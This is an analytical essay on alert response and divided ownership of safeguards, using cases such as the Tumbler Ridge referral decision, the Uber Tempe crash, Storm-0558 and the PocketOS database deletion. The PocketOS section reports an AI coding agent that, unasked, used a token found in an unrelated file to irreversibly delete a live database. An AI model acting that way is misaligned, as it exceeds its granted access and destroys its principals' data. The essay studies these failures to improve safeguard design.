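In June 2025, an automated system at OpenAI flagged a ChatGPT account whose user had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees debated what to do, according to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026). Some saw signs of possible real-world violence and urged the company's leaders to tell Canadian police. The leaders decided not to, but OpenAI banned the account. On 10 February 2026, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school.

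OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal that the user's activity didn't meet its threshold for contacting the police, which was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. It also said it weighs the risk of violence against users' privacy and the distress that unnecessary police involvement can cause people and their families. Sixteen days after the shooting, OpenAI's vice president of global policy wrote to Canada's AI minister that reviewers had not identified "credible and imminent planning" (O'Leary, 2026).

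The reviewers may have applied this threshold correctly, since an attack about eight months away is not imminent in the ordinary sense. But a threshold that requires imminence excludes early warnings, which give the authorities the most time to act. It works better for emergencies than for plans that develop slowly, and a user may never tell a chatbot when a plan becomes definite.

The ban applied only to an account, so the shooter could open another. OpenAI had a system for detecting banned users who return, but it did not catch the shooter's return. The company found the second account only after the shooter's name became public.

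O’Leary promised several changes and described others that OpenAI had already made:

- Reviewers can now refer a case even if the user hasn't discussed the target, means and timing of an attack.
- Experts in mental health and behaviour help assess difficult cases.
- OpenAI will set up direct contacts with Canadian police.
- It will improve its detection of banned users who open new accounts.
- It will periodically reassess the thresholds its automated systems use to flag possible violence.

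O'Leary wrote that if OpenAI discovered the account today, it would refer it under the new criteria. The company had begun revising the criteria several months before the letter, and so before the shooting. A decision not to refer someone can become outdated when the threshold changes, but O'Leary doesn't mention any review of accounts that OpenAI had banned under the old threshold. Such a review might have brought this case back to its staff's attention.

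Critics argue that OpenAI had enough information to act. British Columbia sued the company in September 2026, alleging that its leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police (Law360, *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*). Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) reports that this allegation relies on whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, so it does not independently confirm the newspaper's report. The province wants damages and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence.

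It isn't clear what a referral would have achieved. Local police had already visited the shooter's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns. A report from OpenAI might have led them to do more, or it might have added little to what they knew.

OpenAI already faced 37 claims when British Columbia sued, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. The province's premier blamed the newer lawsuits on OpenAI's decision to walk away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). OpenAI filed dozens of motions to dismiss the cases (Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026). In November it argued that conversations with AI deserve the same free-speech protection as books and video games (McIntyre, *OpenAI asks judge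 to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, 2026).

British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI had refused to share the shooter's ChatGPT conversations with the province (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, 2026). In early December, a US federal judge ordered their release with most redactions removed (The News International, *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits*, 2026). The records should help outsiders judge whether OpenAI's reviewers applied the threshold reasonably, though the ruling doesn't decide whether the company is liable.

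A court order or settlement would bind only OpenAI. Sharma has called for national safeguards covering AI and online platforms (Omid, 2026, *BC government suing OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge mass school shooting*). A common rule on referrals would also let the police prepare for the number and kind of reports they would receive.

### What each response left in place

In all three cases, people eventually dealt with the computer or account that an alert had identified, but the person controlling it had other ways to continue.

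| | Capita | Irish health service | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from first alert to main harm | 7 days until the data theft | 44 days until the ransomware | About 8 months until the shooting |
| Response | Isolated one laptop after 58 hours | Scanned and restarted servers in the last two days | Banned one account |
| What remained | The attackers' administrator access | The attackers' access to many systems | The user's freedom to open another account or act offline |

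The retailer's analyst could make the same mistake by refusing one fraudulent refund and leaving the customer's other accounts open. An alert might prevent this if it listed everything else connected with the event, such as other orders sent to the same address. The accompanying instructions should specify what the analyst has to rule out before closing the alert.

The remedies otherwise differ. Capita needed more analysts and a way to isolate a device automatically. A faster response would have helped the HSE less, unless someone also understood what the alerts meant. More staff or fewer false alarms might not have changed OpenAI's decision, because its employees noticed the case and discussed it, but disagreed about whether to involve the police.

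The incidents also involved different kinds of failure. Capita's was largely a component failure, because its centre missed its own target. The HSE's antivirus setting depended on a responder who wasn't there. If OpenAI's reviewers applied the threshold correctly, any fault lay in the specification. An end-to-end test could have exposed the first two problems before an attack, but it would not have settled how much risk should justify calling the police.

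### Judging an alert once the outcome is known

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable once you know it happened. An investigator who knows that criminals encrypted a hospital's files can easily pick out the Cobalt Strike alert that came before the attack. The staff saw that alert among others, while doing other work, and didn't know which alerts would matter.

Even an investigator with perfect judgement also could not tell from inquiries alone how often a missed alert leads to harm. Inquiries begin with a disaster and look for missed warnings, so they can show that a missed alert preceded the harm, but they leave out the alerts that people closed or answered late without anything bad happening. Estimating the rate would require counting those too.

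The ICO's figures show that Capita responded late to roughly three-quarters of its high-priority alerts in the months before the attack, but the ICO redacted the number of alerts from the published notice. If there were ten a day, Capita would have responded late to more than 1,000 between November and the attack. One of those late responses is known to have led to a large theft, so an analyst who thought that a late response usually did no harm would have been right.

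That doesn't make the delays acceptable. If one late response in 1,000 leads to a £14 million fine, the expected cost is £14,000 per late response, not counting the harm to the people whose data the attackers stole. If only one in 10,000 does, the expected cost is still £1,400, probably far more than it costs to have an analyst isolate a laptop. Counting the late responses that cause no harm can therefore strengthen the argument for more staff.

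Criticism is fairest when it rests on evidence that would look the same if the harm had never happened. The case against Capita is strong by this standard, because before the attack it had set a target and missed it for months, and its managers were concerned. A November 2020 presentation to the HSE board described many of the security weaknesses, although it didn't link them to a large ransomware attack. Hospital A and the Department of Health also recognised the danger before they knew how the attack would end.

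The evidence against OpenAI is more mixed. Some employees urged a referral in June 2025, so their concern was not hindsight. But their judgement is hard to assess without knowing how often staff had urged referrals for users who then harmed nobody. Suppose reviewers examine 5,000 accounts a year for signs of violence, and five belong to people who will later attack someone:

| Threshold | Accounts referred | Future attackers among them | Other people referred |
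|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 50 | 1 | 49 |
| Looser | 1,000 | 4 | 996 |

In this invented example, the looser threshold requires 950 more referrals to reach three more attackers, or about 317 for each. This might be worthwhile if the police have a careful conversation with each person and can sometimes prevent an attack. It looks worse if officers often arrive armed at the home of someone who was writing a crime story. The public is likely to hear about attackers the strict threshold missed, but much less about people who received needless police visits because of the looser one. A company that adjusts its threshold only after a tragedy will therefore tend to loosen it, whether or not the old one was too strict.

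A blind review would be a better test. OpenAI could mix the Tumbler Ridge conversations with similar ones from users who, as far as anyone knows, never attacked anybody. Experts who had not seen the cases or learned their outcomes would decide which to refer. If they referred the Tumbler Ridge case but few of the others, that would suggest OpenAI should have recognised it. If they referred most of the cases, or missed this one, the warning was probably less clear than it now seems. The reviewers might recognise a case that has been in the news, so OpenAI would have to disguise it or use less famous cases.

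Companies can check closed security alerts in a similar way by having someone else thoroughly investigate a random sample each month. This would show how many the analysts had closed correctly and might reveal intrusions nobody had noticed. But random samples are inefficient for rare events. If one closed alert in 1,000 is a real attack, a sample of 100 will contain none about 90% of the time. A company would have to sample the more suspicious alerts more heavily and correct for that when it estimates the overall rate.

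## Incidents in which responsibility for a safeguard was unclear

At Capita and OpenAI, it was clear who had to decide how to respond to the alert. In other incidents, several teams or companies each supplied part of the protection, and each relied on someone else for the part that failed.

### Tempe: three ways to brake

On the night of March 18, 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving software killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Volvo's own safety system, Uber's software and the operator in the driver's seat could each have braked. The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), explains why none of them braked hard before the impact.

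Volvo had fitted the car with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking, both able to detect pedestrians. They worked when a person drove but switched off whenever Uber's software took over. Volvo and Uber said this was partly because Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies, so each system might misread the other's signals. They also said the brakes had no rule for which command took priority if both systems sent one.

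That left emergency braking to Uber's software and the operator. The software's designers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason, so they restricted when and how hard it could brake. In the last seconds, this happened:

| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | The radar detects the woman, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 seconds | The software switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other". Each switch discards her earlier positions, so it never works out that she is crossing |
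| 1.2 seconds | The software predicts a collision that it can't avoid within its braking limit of 7 m/s². It starts a one-second pause, without alerting the operator |
| 0.2 seconds | The pause ends. The software sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 seconds | The operator turns the wheel, with the car travelling at 39 mph |

The pause gave the software time to confirm the hazard and the operator time to take over. After the pause, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed, but only if that could prevent the collision. It was not designed to brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

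Uber's limit on how quickly the braking could build up, 5 m/s³, added to the problem caused by the pause. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that if the software had started braking at once within both limits, the car would still have hit the woman at between 30 and 35 mph. With the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted later, it would have hit her at between 20 and 25 mph.

Uber's procedures required the operator to watch the road and the software, with hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake. Instead, the operator spent about a third of the time the car was moving looking down at a phone streaming a television show. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

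The operator failed to do the job as specified, but the job was also badly designed. Uber expected operators to step in only when a collision was imminent, not whenever the software misclassified something, and they received no signal that the software had begun its pause. Even an operator watching the pedestrian might have waited for the car to react. In the terms of Leveson's STPA, two controllers had overlapping control of the brakes, and each could leave emergency braking to the other.

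Uber had also cut the number of operators per car from two to one about five months before the crash, after a new tablet made it easier to record unusual events. It had cameras facing the operators but rarely checked the video. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, so it had reason to know that the last safeguard, the operator, was unreliable.

Volvo later simulated the crash with its own systems switched on, varying how the woman walked. The car avoided her in 17 of 20 versions and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and the car's speed was at about the upper limit for Volvo's pedestrian protection. But when Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash with a real Volvo and a dummy, the car also avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably.

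When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, Volvo's systems stayed on. Uber had moved its radars to another frequency, and the two companies had agreed when each system's braking command would take priority. The obstacles to running the systems together were therefore solvable. Uber also removed the pause, allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash, and made the software retain an object's earlier path when its classification changed. It put a second person back in each car and added a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds.

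The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. Contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight, the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's weak supervision of testing.

### Storm-0558: a check that the library did not make

Responsibility can be just as unclear inside one company. In May and June 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The group used a stolen Microsoft key that should have worked only for consumer accounts.

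When someone logs in, Microsoft issues a token, a digital pass signed with a secret key. A service that receives a token has to check two things:

- Is the signature genuine?
- Is the key that made it valid for this kind of account?

Microsoft used separate signing keys for consumer and organisation accounts. According to Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023), it began publishing information about both kinds of key in one place in September 2018, because customers wanted applications that worked with both kinds of account. It clarified its documentation on which key to use for which accounts. It also supplied a software library that checked the signature, but it did not update the library to check that the key matched the type of account.

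In 2022, the mail system started using the shared list of keys. Its developers assumed that the library performed all the validation, so they did not add the second check. The mail system therefore accepted a token signed with a consumer key for access to a government mailbox.

Microsoft calls the second check "required", which makes its absence a fault in the mail system. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), an inquiry by a US government panel, puts more emphasis on the library. It found that Microsoft had not adequately updated the development kits, which its partners also used, to distinguish between the two kinds of key. Both descriptions fit the facts, because the library correctly did the limited job it had always done, but the mail developers expected it to do more.

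Ordinary tests could easily have missed the gap. A correct token would have been accepted and one with a forged signature rejected, as intended. Only a test using a token with a genuine signature from the wrong kind of key would have shown that no component was making the second check.

Microsoft has since added the check to the library. This is better than another reminder in the documentation because it also protects services whose developers wrongly assume that the library does everything. However, the check protects a service only once the service uses the new version.

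### PocketOS: a deletion that took nine seconds

On April 24, 2026, the AI coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking and payment software for car-rental businesses. Railway, a hosting company, ran the servers that held the data. PocketOS's founder and Railway have both published accounts of the incident.

Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* gives the founder's side. The agent was working in staging, a separate environment for trying out changes, when it found that some login details didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, Railway's term for a unit of storage. It found an access token in an unrelated file and sent Railway a single command to delete the volume, which held the live data.

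Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives Railway's side and agrees on the main facts. Railway's programming interface (API) accepted the command because the token was valid, as it would have for a person or a script. Users had 48 hours to undo such a deletion if they made it on Railway's website, but deletions made through the API took effect immediately.

| Party | Safeguards it supplied | What it relied on |
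|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Written rules for the agent, a staging environment and backups on Railway | That a token made for managing web domains couldn't delete data |
| Cursor | An instruction against destructive commands, and advertised guardrails for live systems | That the model would obey the instruction, or the guardrails would stop it |
| Railway | An undo period on its website, tokens with narrower access, and separate disaster backups | That anyone with a valid token meant the command they sent |

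Cursor's entry in the last column is an inference from its design. Neither Cursor nor Anthropic had issued a statement when Tom's Hardware published *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*. It is also unclear what protection Anthropic's model training was supposed to provide. Crane blames Cursor and Railway and puts off the question of the model maker's responsibility.

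The deletion was partly an interface failure, because Railway's API behaved as designed. The API accepted a token as proof that somebody had decided on the deletion, while PocketOS thought of the token as a tool for one minor task. The agent's decision to delete was a separate failure, since nobody had asked it to delete anything.

Crane emphasizes the agent's "confession", in which it listed the rules it had broken. This is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a language model asked to explain a mistake can produce a plausible explanation from the conversation and the rules it was given, whether or not those rules affected its decision. The confession is still useful because it quotes the Cursor rule, which forbids destructive *git* commands, the kind that change a project's code history. The agent instead sent a command to a hosting company's API, so the rule may not have covered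 this deletion, even if its purpose was obvious.

The two accounts disagree about whether Railway's tokens can be limited. Crane writes that they can't, and that each gives complete access. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offers tokens for a single workspace or project, and that PocketOS's token had the widest access possible. But he concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the choice clear, and that the easiest path led to a token with more access than the job needed. The project tokens he describes limit where a command can act but not which commands are allowed, so a token for managing the live site's domains might still have been able to delete its data.

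Crane and Abdelwahab also describe the backups differently. Crane could find only a three-month-old copy and quotes a warning in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion also made the backups look unavailable, but that Railway keeps disaster backups elsewhere. Railway recovered the data within days. By then, PocketOS had spent a Saturday rebuilding bookings from payment records and emails while its clients' customers arrived to collect their cars.

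Railway has since extended the 48-hour undo period to deletions through the API and delayed the deletion of backups. Abdelwahab claims that this problem therefore can't happen again. The changes do prevent instant deletion through this command, but the undo period helps only if someone notices the deletion within 48 hours, and it doesn't stop an agent from overwriting data inside a volume. He also recommends a newer connection for agents, which offers a fixed set of tools and leaves no tokens on the user's computer. A fixed set of tools would not have stopped this agent if it could still find an old token in a file.

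### Chatbots and voting: which interface has the safeguards?

Sometimes the parties disagree about whether a safeguard was switched on. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reports on a test of seven chatbots conducted for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October 2026, 14% of their answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Anthropic's Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

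Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the developer interface, which other companies use to build Claude into their own products. The nonprofit said it got similar results on the web interface that ordinary users see.

Both statements could be true if the safeguards were missing from one interface and made little difference on the other. Testers could also miss a worthwhile improvement and describe the results as "comparable". If the safeguards reduced wrong answers from 33% to 25%, testers would need about 500 answers from each interface to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They should ask both interfaces the same questions on the same day, since voting information changes.

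Meta had made a similar objection to an earlier study, in which researchers judged 51% of chatbots' answers inaccurate. According to the US broadcaster VOA, Meta criticised the researchers for using a developer interface instead of its public product. The objection is reasonable if the study is meant to show what Meta's own users see. But people also use chatbots that other companies have built through developer interfaces, which may lack the public product's safeguards.

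OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announces that ChatGPT now includes voting information from Democracy Works, an organisation that compiles it with election officials. A local newspaper that built a voting assistant on an OpenAI model might not get this information. If OpenAI expects the newspaper to add its own source and the newspaper thinks the model already has one, neither will provide one. Model developers could prevent this by publishing a list of the safeguards that run on each interface.

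### How the EU AI Act divides the duties

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, assigns most duties to two roles. A *provider* develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A *deployer* uses the system in its work. The most detailed duties apply to systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as many of those used for hiring or credit scoring:

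| | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | Builds in ways for people to oversee the system, or specifies what the deployer must set up | Assigns people with the necessary competence, training and authority |
| Records | Designs the system to log events automatically | Keeps the logs under its control for at least six months |
| Monitoring | Collects and analyses data on how the system performs in use | Monitors the system according to the provider's instructions |
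| Faults | Corrects, disables or withdraws a system that breaks the rules | Suspends use if it has reason to think the system poses a serious risk, and informs the provider |

The rows are linked, so the Act deliberately gives both parties part of each job. If a provider builds a stop button, its oversight duty includes telling the deployer who should press it. The deployer must appoint someone with the authority to stop the system. Under the deployer's rule, Capita's customers would have been better off with analysts who could cut a connection themselves.

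A company also takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, modifies it substantially, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider must then usually cooperate and supply the necessary information. The provider of a high-risk system also needs a written agreement with the companies that supply its tools and components, specifying what information, technical access and other help they will give. Many free and open-source components are exempt from this requirement.

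Makers of general-purpose models, such as those behind Claude and ChatGPT, have had separate duties since August 2025. They must tell companies that build on a model what it can and cannot do, in enough detail for those companies to meet their own obligations.

Under the 2024 text of the EU AI Act, most duties for high-risk AI were to apply from August 2, 2026, and those for AI in products such as medical devices from August 2, 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028 at the latest, respectively. Companies should therefore take their deadlines from the current consolidated text, not from summaries of the original law.

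The Act's high-risk rules wouldn't cover much of what happened in these incidents, wherever it took place. The list of high-risk uses doesn't include general coding agents, and separate legislation covers most of the requirements for cars. The retailer's refund monitor probably isn't high-risk either, because the Act exempts fraud detection from its credit-scoring category. For such systems, contracts and general law mostly determine who has which duties.

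Two roles, developer and deployer, are also too few for some cases. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, lists Cursor, its maker Anysphere and Anthropic as alleged developers in the PocketOS case, and PocketOS and Crane as deployers. Railway appears in the description but in neither role, although its API carried out the deletion and its backups saved the data. In Tempe, Uber both developed and deployed the software, so a law that divides duties between two companies would not have settled which Uber department had to make sure the car could brake.

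American rules required less at the time of that crash. The federal government invited companies to submit a safety assessment but didn't require one, and Arizona required no application for tests with a person in the car. The NTSB recommended making the federal assessments mandatory. It also recommended that Arizona have experts review each company's plan, including its measures against operator inattention, before granting a permit.

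Liability law, by contrast, decides who pays after harm has occurred. New EU product liability rules, which apply to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, treat software as a product and can make several companies jointly liable for the same damage. An injured person can then claim the whole amount from one of them, which may seek a share from the others. The rules protect individuals, so a business like PocketOS couldn't use them to recover the cost of its lost records.

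### One owner or several?

The main argument for giving a safeguard a single owner is that someone has to compare its parts. In Tempe, switching off Volvo's automatic braking, pausing Uber's own braking and removing the second operator were separate decisions with separate justifications. Together, they left one distracted person as the only protection. Uber had no dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations had those duties, and the move to one operator was an operational decision that let the company run more test cars. An owner with no stake in the number of cars might have asked whether anything other than the operator would brake in the last second before a crash.

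Naming an owner for a safeguard achieves little unless that owner has the information to see a mismatch and the authority to fix it. The operator in the Tempe crash was clearly responsible for emergencies but got an alert only 0.2 seconds before the impact. Microsoft owned both the library and the mail system, yet its developers misunderstood what the library did. Participants in NIST's workshops raised the same point when they asked who could act on what a monitor finds.

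In these cases, the evidence favours overlapping duties. Volvo's automatic braking would probably have prevented the death in Tempe or made the impact much less severe. Railway's disaster backups saved data that every earlier safeguard had failed to protect. The US State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the email theft, through an alert the department had written. A customer can share the job of monitoring only if the supplier gives it the data, and this alert used a log available only with a more expensive licence.

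Overlap can also make people less careful. In the earlier backup calculation, two independent safeguards that each missed 10% together missed only 1%. But if two teams check refunds independently and each relaxes because the other is there, each might miss 40% of frauds. Together they would then miss 16%, more than the 10% one careful team would miss alone. The two teams do better than one careful team only if each misses less than about 32%.

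The checks also have to be independent. Cursor's instruction and PocketOS's rules were safeguards from two companies, but both were text that the same model had to follow, so one error by the model could defeat both. An undo period in Railway's API would have worked regardless of what the model did.

Overlapping safeguards can also issue conflicting commands, which was one reason Uber switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking. The two companies eventually solved this by agreeing which system's commands would take priority. This required engineering work by both companies and a decision that the extra protection was worth it.

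The two approaches are compatible if one party is responsible for the whole safeguard while several have duties within it. That party then makes sure that the duties fit together and that nobody becomes less careful because others also have duties. This seems the best reading of the four cases, but it is a judgement, because none of them compares arrangements. Uber, for example, changed its software, staffing and management at the same time and cut its top test speed from 45 to 25 mph, so it would be impossible to tell how much of any later improvement in safety was due to the new safety department.

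Choosing who owns a safeguard is harder between companies than within one. PocketOS was the only party that knew all its safeguards, and it could have tried its domain token on an empty test volume, but it couldn't change Railway's API. Railway could, and one change protected all its customers, including those who would never have thought of the test. It therefore makes sense to give the supplier the duties it can carry out once for everyone, and the customer those that depend on the customer's own setup.

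For the retailer, the payments team is the natural owner because it controls the commit. The fraud vendor should still have to report outages and changes to its scores, and the support team should have to limit what its agent can do. The payments team could extend its dummy-refund test by switching off one of these protections at a time to see whether the others back it up.
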